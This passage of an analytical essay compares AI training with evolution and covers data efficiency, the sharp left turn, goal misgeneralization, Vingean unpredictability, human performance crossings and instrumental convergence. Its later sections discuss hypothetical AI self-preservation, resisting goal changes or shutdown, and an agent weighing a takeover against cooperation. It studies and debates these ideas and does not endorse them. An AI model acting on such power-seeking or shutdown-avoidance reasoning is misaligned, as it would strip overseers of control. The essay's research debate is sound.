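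Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a similar view in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He placed pretraining between evolution and human learning, because a model starts with random parameters while a baby's brain already has organized connections. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

| Proposed match | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning in one lifetime |
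|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Training | What the finished model learns during a task |
| Training as lifetime learning (Byrnes) | Engineers designing the code | Training |
| Something in between (Karpathy, Amodei) | Part of what training does | The rest of training, and in-context learning |

The processes themselves differ in several ways that matter for these matches:

| | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Training a model |
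|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Synapses | Parameters |
| What each round passes to the next | At most 750 megabytes of genes, plus any culture | Nearly everything the brain has retained | Every parameter (5.6 terabytes for Kimi K3) |
| Length of a round | One generation | A moment | One adjustment, often a few seconds |
| Who chooses the objective | Nobody | Nobody chose the inborn drives, but parents and teachers add goals | Developers |

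Judging by the first three rows of the table, training is much more like learning in one lifetime than like evolution. Both training and lifetime learning change the network's connections directly and keep the whole network from one moment to the next. Training resembles evolution in its starting point, since a model with random parameters has to acquire whatever a baby inherits. The intermediate position is therefore the most plausible one for estimating how much data a machine should need.

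### Words heard and words read

Frank (2023) estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month. That comes to 60 million words by age five and roughly 200 million by age 20. The 15 trillion word fragments used to train Llama 3.1 equal about 11 trillion words, more than 50,000 times what the 20-year-old has heard.

Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* also arrives at 200 million fragments for a person, and compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions for leading models. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, but by his figures the ratio is 50,000 at ten trillion fragments and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

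Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who wants AI to learn from video, argues that such comparisons leave out most of what a child takes in. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has received about the same amount of data through the eyes.

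His figure for vision is reasonable. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* gives his estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Over 16,000 hours, that is about 7 × 10¹³ bytes from each eye, and the two eyes see mostly the same things.

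| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's total divided by person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or word-fragments, to adulthood | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Patel's estimate including the senses, to adulthood | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 100 to 10,000 |
| Bytes of vision by age four, or of text | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 1 |

The ratio depends so much on the unit because bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. One second of video looks much like the next, while a page of text may contain several new facts. Patel also points out that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. LeCun answers that blind children learn through touch, but the skin has only a few hundred thousand touch fibers, compared with about two million fibers in the optic nerves. Vision may help children learn the meanings of words, but it doesn't seem necessary for learning language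 from so few words. Patel's claim that deaf people manage with far less language is less convincing, because deaf children of signing parents are surrounded by a full language from birth.

### Training models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model performs when trained on about as many words as a child hears. The standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, and the 2026 contest adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). At Frank's upper rate, a child hears 100 million words in about eight years.

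A model can use those words more intensively than a child can. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants may go through the data ten times and that the rules don't limit computation. A model in the larger track can therefore read a billion words, counting repeats. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes another track that lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one. If the larger model trained on far more text, it can pass some of what it learned from that text to the smaller one.

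The results have been good for grammar. The 2024 winner, by Charpentier and Samuel, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. After training on 100 million words, it picked the grammatical sentence in about 86% of test pairs, compared with about 89% for people. But on a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored only about 58%, where guessing would score 50%. Training on about as many words as a child encounters was nearly enough to learn this part of English grammar, but not enough to learn what a child knows about objects and people.

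If LeCun is right, images should help with the second problem. In the 2024 contest's track for models that learned from both images and text, no entry beat the organizers' baseline models. This isn't a fair test of his view, since captioned pictures are very different from four years of moving around and handling things. The organizers also found that entries trained with more computation tended to do better, so more computation can partly make up for scarce data.

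*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* reports that the 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word track used another version of the fill-in-the-blanks method, which changed how it chose the hidden words as training went on. Such changes let a model learn more from the same sentences.

### Why people need less data

One possible explanation is that brains are larger than models, since larger networks learn more from each example. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that the error of a language model with N parameters, trained on D word-fragments, roughly follows:

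error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model can avoid, A and B are constants, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. For a fixed amount of training compute, error is lowest when the term for parameters is β/α, or 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term completely. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old size before the error returned to its old level, so the model could do with less data by a factor of:

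1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. Even an infinitely large network would therefore close little of a 50,000-fold gap. But the formula describes networks trained by current methods, and a brain that learns differently may follow a different curve.

Inherited knowledge is another possible explanation. Patel points out that the genome can't hold the parameters of a large model, but even a few rules that direct a baby's attention to faces and voices might make each hour of experience much more useful.

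Prior knowledge also helps people learn new tasks. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years seeing and moving. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much such knowledge helps by changing the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, monsters and other objects. The rules stayed the same, but people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2.

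Trained models also learn faster when they can build on what they know. Amodei thinks they adapt very well to information in their context. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay responds that a pretrained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts to master a new skill such as formatting documents, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. Prior knowledge therefore leaves part of how people learn unexplained.

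The data gap doesn't show that human-level AI is far off. Patel himself argues that developers can afford very inefficient training because they spread its cost over billions of uses. The gap matters more for work where examples are scarce or the problem changes before anyone can collect them.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a forecast that depends on an analogy between training and evolution. He expected AI systems' abilities to carry over suddenly from their training tasks to almost everything else, as human abilities carried over from foraging to spaceflight. He called this the "sharp left turn", and he expected the methods developers had used to keep the systems' goals acceptable to stop working at about the same time.

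Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied in 2023 that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. When other animals die, most of what they learned is lost, so their species' abilities improve only as fast as selection changes the genome. Humans escaped this limit when culture let them pass some of their learning to later generations.

Pope estimated the effect by assuming that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. That is more than a billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes only one. Even if culture kept just one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. Treating one adjustment of a brain as equal to one generation of selection is little more than a guess, but the factor is so large that the argument would hold even if the guess were far off.

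Gradient descent changes the model's parameters directly and keeps every change for the next step. Pope argued that to recreate the human situation, a developer would have to give an inner learning process about a billion times as much computation as the outer one and repeatedly delete what the inner process had learned. Developers have no reason to do this. In one well-known method with two levels of learning, the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing most or all of the inner level.

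Critics can reply that today's models have a similar bottleneck after training, since they lose much of what they work out during a task. Patel told Karpathy that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has room in its parameters for about 0.07 bits per fragment of training text. Its working memory takes up 320 kilobytes per fragment of the current conversation, about 35 million times as much. But most of that memory can't be new information, because identifying one of the model's roughly 128,000 possible fragments takes only 17 bits.

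Relative to training, this lost learning also involves much less computation than in Pope's account of evolution. A model trained on ten trillion fragments would have to process 30 trillion in use to match the computation of its training. Even if customers used it a hundred times that much, the ratio of computation in use to computation in training would be a hundred, far below the billion in Pope's account. Letting models keep what they learn during use could still speed up progress a great deal, but these figures give no reason to expect a jump like the human one.

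Pope also accepted that progress could be rapid for other reasons, since AI systems might speed up AI research or improve themselves by seeking out new training data. People who fear the sharp left turn can answer that these are the developments that worry them, whether or not they resemble evolution. AI had partly begun to speed up AI research by early 2026, when Amodei said that it was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. He called this a weak measure, because software engineers do much more than write lines of code.

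Human history also includes more than one acceleration. People had shared knowledge for tens of thousands of years before science and industry appeared, so the start of cultural transmission can't explain the whole rise. Pope could reply that writing, printing and larger populations each let people keep and share more. Byrnes agrees that evolution is the wrong match for training, but in 2025 he defended part of Soares's concern. He pointed out that humans developed science without an outside teacher, so a machine that learned as humans do might also go far beyond its training data. Pope's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how learning accumulates between generations, not how far a capable learner can get by itself.

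### Whether a system wants what its training rewards

The second forecast concerns motives. Biologists measure evolutionary success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A niece or nephew counts half as much as a child because, on average, they share half as many of the individual's genes.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use humans as an example of training that produced the wrong goals. Natural selection favored fitness for millions of years, but people evolved desires for things like sugar and sex, which usually led to more surviving offspring at the time. Once people had the technology to satisfy these desires directly, they made calorie-free sweeteners and used contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to similarly produce a system whose desires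 led to good results during training but could lead to very different results once the system had more options.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the simplest objection, that evolution isn't a person and never wanted anything. But it also gives a version of the argument that avoids this problem. This version treats evolution as a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Humans don't try to minimize that loss function, so AI systems may not try to minimize theirs.

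Others reply that humans have done well by evolution's standard. The population has grown at least 800-fold since farming began, and most parents love their children. The usual answer is that people who wanted to spread their genes would compete to donate to sperm and egg banks, and that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below replacement level. The two sides partly disagree about how close a match should count as success.

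A more important objection is that developers choose the training signal. Evolution could only favor whatever led to more offspring, and each lifetime produced only one result. Developers can reward honesty or obedience directly, check a system's behavior many times a day, and change the reward when they see a problem. People who breed dogs for friendliness have much the same advantage over natural selection.

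Yudkowsky and Soares answer that choosing a reward is different from choosing what a system wants. The reward depends on behavior, and a system might behave well because it cares about people, likes approval, or has some stranger motive that produces the same actions. Developers can't yet read a system's goals from its parameters, so they may not know which motive they have produced. In 2022, Soares made the related point that apes could not have aimed for genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but humans didn't adopt it as their goal even once they could understand it.

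The other main objection is that gradient descent acts directly on the parameters that produce behavior, while evolution could only change genes. A genome builds a brain with certain inborn rewards, and the brain then develops its goals through experience. Pope therefore denies that humans are an example of a system trained in one environment behaving differently in another. He treats people today and people 50,000 years ago as separate training runs with different data. In his view, modern people like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, which is the normal result of learning.

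Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ in their details, but they think the main problem remains, because many different sets of goals can produce the same behavior in training and the search settles on whichever one it reaches first. More direct control over parameters may change which goals a system gets, but it doesn't guarantee the intended ones. I think the objections make humans a weaker basis for estimating how far an AI system's goals would be from the intended ones, since the signal and the method of adjustment both differ.

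*The Selfish Machine* discusses a different inference from evolution, which people often confuse with this one. Natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so any evolved mind, even an alien one, may well be selfish and want power. Optimists reply that AI needn't inherit these traits because engineers design it. This doesn't rebut Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument requires only that an AI system's goals differ from the intended ones.

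### A test for evolutionary analogies

Someone who draws an analogy between evolution and AI should be able to name the mechanism the two share and say what would be different without it. For the sharp left turn, the proposed mechanism is that each generation loses most of what it learns. If AI has the same bottleneck, systems that keep what they learn during use should start to improve much faster than before; otherwise, they should improve at about the usual rate.

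A system can acquire unintended motives by learning to pursue something that merely accompanies the intended goal during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen without evolution. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right end. When they put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agent made this mistake much less often.

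This experiment is better evidence about gradient descent than human history is, because the researchers could remove the suspected cause and see what changed. It also supports both sides of the dispute, since the agent learned the wrong goal but developers could correct it by changing the training. To do that, they had to know that the coin's position was the problem, which is much easier to see in a simple game than in a system that works across many fields.

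## What can be predicted about a more capable system

In the coin experiment, the researchers understood the game far better than the agent did, so they could work out what it had learned to pursue. People forecasting the behavior of an AI system more capable than themselves don't have that advantage. Some writers have concluded that such forecasts are impossible.

### Vinge's limit

The best-known version of this claim comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He once tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI safety encyclopedia Arbital.

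In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called this event the Singularity, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection changes them, but people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to do this at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

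The usual argument for a limit on prediction is that if you could predict every move of a better chess player, you could play just as well by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up being able to predict its exact moves, at least without a computer's help.

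This argument applies only to predicting exact actions, so it doesn't show that the whole future becomes unknowable. Vinge himself later defended a weaker claim in an open email discussion, which began after Hanson invited comments on the singularity idea in 1998 (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge wrote only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He added that he enjoyed speculating about the result, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so.

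*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes several people who thought that much about a more capable system would remain predictable. Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought its makers' values would largely determine what it did with the matter it reached. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. For example, no system, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

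Such exclusions are only as reliable as the theories behind them. Yampolskiy also quotes the reply that people in the tenth century could not have imagined what people in the twentieth could do, even though both had the same kind of brain. A tenth-century scholar might have correctly predicted that people would still want food, health and military power, but could not have predicted antibiotics or nuclear weapons.

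### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Yudkowsky accepted the argument that we can't predict a more capable system's exact moves, but pointed out that their result can be easy to predict. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can confidently predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict any of the turns. People now call this combination Vingean uncertainty.

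In chess, the Elo rating system shows how confident such a prediction can be. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Expected score in ten games |
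|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 9.9 |

Suppose a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves. The chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is (½)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But if the stronger player is rated 800 points higher, the same spectator can predict the winner and almost always be right.

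Deep Blue is the standard example, but its lead over Kasparov was too small for a confident prediction that it would win. Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov won their first match in 1996 by 4–2, which corresponds to a lead of 120 Elo points. According to *Chess and Informatics*, Deep Blue won the rematch by 3.5–2.5, which corresponds to a lead of only 58 points. The programmers knew that Deep Blue would play to win, but they could be much less sure that it would succeed.

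A commenter on the forum thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coin tosses have the same property. Nobody can predict a single toss, but in 1,000 tosses the share of heads will almost certainly be between 45% and 55%. The commenter asked what intelligence adds to ordinary statistics.

In an example from Arbital, you assign a probability to each move the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations for the next move are the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. The probabilities for single coin tosses are enough to calculate the overall result, but the probabilities for single chess moves aren't, because Deep Blue's choices depend on how good the moves really are, while RandomBlue's depend only on your guesses.

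A surprising move from RandomBlue is therefore probably a blunder, while a surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something you missed and your position is worse than you believed.

### Where the prediction fails

Yudkowsky can predict that his friend will reach the airport only if he knows that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city. Such predictions generally require a known goal, a situation in which skill decides the result, and a reliable measure of skill. Chess between rated players meets all three conditions, but few situations outside games do.

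The rules of chess define winning, but nobody can look up an AI system's goal. Anyone who believed that the agent in the coin experiment wanted the coin would have predicted the wrong result once the coin moved. With a more skilled agent, that prediction would have been wrong more often, because the agent would have reached the end of the level more reliably. Confidence in a system's abilities therefore helps us predict results only if we also know its goal.

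Even when a system's goal is known, more skill may barely improve its results. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the game. In other cases, chance limits every player. AI Impacts calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times (5¹²) and is as large as the disks. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

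Weather forecasting has the same problem. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, reducing the initial error a thousandfold would extend the useful forecast by about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could put a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the measurements.

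Control is sometimes possible despite this limit on prediction. A pinball player can use the flippers to correct the ball's path every few seconds without knowing where it will be in a minute. Similarly, a driver can take another street if a road is closed. A more capable system might therefore achieve its aims in a chaotic world if it can keep observing and acting, but not if success depends on one early decision.

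Financial markets make skill hard to measure as well as hard to use. Suppose a trader beats the market by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The trader has only about a 60% chance of being ahead of the market after one year, and about an 84% chance after 16 years. Competitors would probably copy the method long before then. If several equally capable AI systems traded against each other, we could know that all of them were far better than people and still not know which would profit.

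A measure of skill can mislead even in a game. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human, but in 2022 Wang and colleagues trained another program to exploit it. Their program was not a strong Go player in general, but it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into serious mistakes. A rating summarizes results against past opponents, so it may not reflect a weakness that none of them exploited. There is no agreed rating for how well an AI system runs a company or a laboratory, and measured trends in AI progress mostly cover tasks where success is easy to check.

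### Aims that serve almost any goal

Some of a system's intermediate aims may be predictable even if its final goal is unknown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces this idea, called instrumental convergence, mainly to papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Whether an agent's goal is to fetch coffee or make paperclips, it will do better if it continues to exist and has more resources and information. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since an agent that no longer aims to make paperclips will make fewer of them. Tarsney notes that most of these intermediate aims are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

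Arbital illustrates the idea with an imaginary alien machine. Engineers who found superconducting cables inside it could infer that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. They might be surer of the machine's methods than of its purpose, whereas someone watching a strong chess player is surer of the player's goal than of the moves.

Tarsney tested the idea mathematically, using agents with randomly generated goals. Suppose one path leads to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose between A and B. Half of the agents prefer B and take the second path. The other half prefer A, can get it either way, and pick a path at random, so 75% of the agents take the path with more options.

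The result is stronger if a path improves the agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that goal is, as gaining money or computing power might. Almost every agent will then choose that path and accept a small risk to get onto it. Survival fits the weaker result, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and so still has the one option it would have had if destroyed.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. One path might make an agent rich but closely watched, while another might leave it poor but free. Tarsney proves that in many situations no general definition of power can rank the options, so a forecaster would need to know the agent's goals. He thinks the prediction is more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that any other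 agent has.

Even then, the choice depends on what the agent can get without taking power. Suppose a successful takeover would satisfy its goals completely and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If the agent expects to achieve 90% of what it wants by cooperating with people, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90%. If it expects to achieve only 10%, a chance slightly above 10% is enough. Instrumental convergence doesn't establish how much the agent could achieve by cooperating or how likely a takeover would be to succeed.

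In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help many agents, but argues that they may not pursue it, or may not pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law.

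Thorstad applies this criticism to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) about how many possible goals make it best to keep options open. In a simple version, an agent will end up in one of 100 states, and each is equally likely to be its favorite. Being shut down is one state and staying on leaves the other 99 available, so 99% of possible agents avoid shutdown. Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had 900 states, it would contain the favorite of about 90% of agents (900 of 999).

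The number of states seems to be a poor guide to what an agent will do. If it were a good guide, developers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, but a sensible agent might see little difference between counting sheep in 900 ways and being switched off. The theorem describes a population of possible goals. Developers also don't choose from that population at random, and training may produce a very unrepresentative sample of it.

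Thorstad's evidence that advanced systems will have suitable restraints is weaker. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows a language model can recognize a badly specified goal, but its answer to a hypothetical question is a poor test of what it would do during a long task with real opportunities to act. People who expect power-seeking can also reply that Thorstad doesn't rob banks because of his other values, and whether AI systems will reliably have such values is the point in dispute.

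### Yampolskiy's argument and Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy tried to prove that people can't predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He argued that if a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

If Yampolskiy's argument works, it shows that nobody can predict all of a smarter system's decisions, but someone could still predict 99% of them. For example, a weak chess player can often predict a grandmaster's move when only one piece can recapture. The argument also equates being equally smart with making the same decisions, and it doesn't cover a person who predicts the system by running a copy of it on another computer. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make better-than-random statistical predictions,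 and he expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to share certain instrumental goals, which is also a prediction.

He concludes that AI can never be completely safe. But a system can be unpredictable in one way and reliable in another. A chess program can check every move against the rules before playing it, so its programmers can know it will never move a rook diagonally, even if they can't predict which move it will play. It is much harder to write and enforce equally clear rules for an AI system acting in the world, and it may not be possible.

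Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its output has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem builds on Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever stops.

Turing proved by contradiction that no checker can correctly predict whether every program will stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program.

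This result extends to a program's output. Any program can be modified to print nothing while it runs and then print "1" if it stops. A checker that could decide for every program whether it ever prints "1" would therefore also decide whether every program stops, which is impossible. A similar construction works for other properties of a program's output.

The word "every" is essential, because some programs are easy to predict, such as one whose only line prints "1". A checker can also be right about every program it judges if it is allowed to answer "don't know" about the rest. Engineers can then write programs that such a checker can handle. In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification.

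A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment and then stops, unlike the difficult programs in Turing's proof. Anyone with the model's parameters, its exact input and the random numbers it uses can predict the next fragment by running a copy. This doesn't help much with predicting what the model will do next month, because nobody knows what input it will receive then. Developers can test many inputs, but far too few to cover everything users and other programs might send.

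Running a program may also be the quickest way to find out what it does, a property that Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behavior of some irreducible systems is still predictable. Similarly, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Researchers would like to find equally simple summaries of how an AI system behaves, but neither Rice's theorem nor Wolfram's idea shows whether such summaries exist.

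### Whether people are in the chimpanzee's position

In the 1998 discussion, Vinge guessed that the coming change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", and a human. He had earlier distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human one from a mind that is qualitatively better, and he doubted that a sped-up dog would reach a human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. If a superintelligence is to people as people are to dogs, extra time won't help people understand it.

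Earlier in the same discussion, computer scientist Hal Finney considered an even more extreme comparison, in which a superintelligence is to humans as humans are to insects. Insects have no idea what people are thinking, but butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have lived very successfully alongside us. An insect's inborn model of the world predicts people fairly well at the level of detail that matters to the insect. Finney expected humans could similarly predict some simple aspects of a superintelligence's behavior.

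His examples are species whose instincts happened to keep working. A butterfly's instincts don't prepare it for pesticides, or for its meadow being turned into a parking lot. The insects' predictions therefore fail when people do something new on a large scale, and those cases would matter most to humans living with a superintelligence.

People also have advantages that chimpanzees lacked with humans, which make the comparison too pessimistic. People design AI systems, choose what they learn and can test copies of them before release. Much of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees can't read our books, but people could learn at least some of what an AI system discovered.

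The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Similarly, any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. People can extend their memory with paper and machines, and invent new words and notations when they need them. On this view, an AI system could think faster and remember more than people, but no explanation would be permanently beyond us, and there could be no further step like the one from chimpanzee to human.

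Deutsch's claim that human understanding has no limit in principle is hard to test, since people might not notice a concept they were unable to form. But even if he is right, understanding may take too long to be useful. The 100-billion-parameter language model described earlier needs about 200 billion operations to produce one word-fragment. A person doing one operation a second on paper would need more than 6,000 years. Each step would be easy, but at the end the person might still not know why the model produced that fragment.

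Scale causes a similar problem even when a system explains itself in ordinary language. Suppose 10,000 copies each write 50 words a second. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about four days to read what the copies write in one second. Summaries would help, but the reader would have to trust whoever wrote them.

People can often check a result that they could not have found. Multiplying two large primes to confirm the answer takes far less work than finding them from their product, and mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have thought of. This makes oversight more practical where there is a clear test of success, but a plan whose effects take ten years to appear has no such test.

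Universality also gives little reason to think people could predict what a superintelligence will discover. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that nobody can foresee the content of future discoveries, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. This resembles the argument about chess moves. People who could eventually understand everything a superintelligence discovered would therefore still have to wait for its discoveries, and they might face some consequences of a discovery before they understood it.

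## How machines have passed human performance, and how well it was foreseen

People who can't predict what a more capable system will discover can still try to predict how well it will do on a test. Many such predictions can now be checked. To judge them, it helps to know how much human performance varies, because a machine that beats most people at a task may still be far behind the best.

### How wide the human range is

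Human brains share almost the same design. Two people typically differ in about 0.1% of the letters in their DNA, compared with 1.37% between humans and chimpanzees. Some writers therefore argue that the range from the least to the most able person must be a tiny part of the possible range of intelligence. On this view, AI would pass through the human range so quickly that we would hardly notice.

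Grace (2015) rejects this inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. An inventor whose first car reaches two miles per hour shouldn't expect it to match the fast ones soon. A slow car in the yard may only need a new fuel tank, because someone has already done nearly all the design work for a fast one, but the inventor has not yet done that work.

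Harmful mutations may cause much of the variation in human intelligence. If so, the amount of variation depends on how often new mutations appear and how quickly natural selection removes them, and people would vary a lot no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. One commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of a design they already had. Grace answered that the best AI system at any time is the best one developers know how to build, so it would be strange if it were a broken version of a good design.

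Her argument removes one reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts, the research group she founded, looked at how long it had taken in practice:

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| *StarCraft* | Beginner to top professional | About 21 years |
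| Image recognition (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | About 3 years |

Chess programs improved fairly steadily. Mac Hack, a program from 1967, had a rating of roughly 1,500, and Kasparov's was about 2,800 when Deep Blue beat him 30 years later. That is a gain of about 43 points a year, enough for each year's best program to score about 56% against the previous year's. The rate of improvement did not change noticeably when programs reached the level of an average club player.

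The image-recognition figure is less reliable because it depends on very few people. One person who practiced sorting photographs into 1,000 categories got 5.1% wrong, where an answer counted as right if any of five guesses was correct. A second person, who had practiced less, got 12% wrong. The best system's error rate fell from about 16% in 2012 to under 4% in 2015.

Recent language models have quickly crossed wide ranges of human performance on some tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that educated people outside the field score 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and experts score 81%. A system based on GPT-4 scored about 39% when the test appeared in November 2023, and OpenAI's o3 scored 88% in December 2024. Models covered most of the distance between non-experts and experts in about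 a year.

These cases don't give a typical crossing time. The effort behind them also differed greatly, since chess programmers in the 1970s had far less money and computing power than today's AI companies.

### Why scores jump when training error doesn't

Developers can predict a language model's training error quite well. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the finished model's error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The error is an average over an enormous number of word fragments, so a skill that appears suddenly hardly changes it, even though the score on a test of that skill can change a great deal.

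If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per part | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When accuracy on each part of a ten-part question rises from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%, assuming errors are independent. The same progress would therefore look much more sudden on a test that requires a perfect answer than on one that gives credit for each part.

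*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it just by extending the smaller models' scores.

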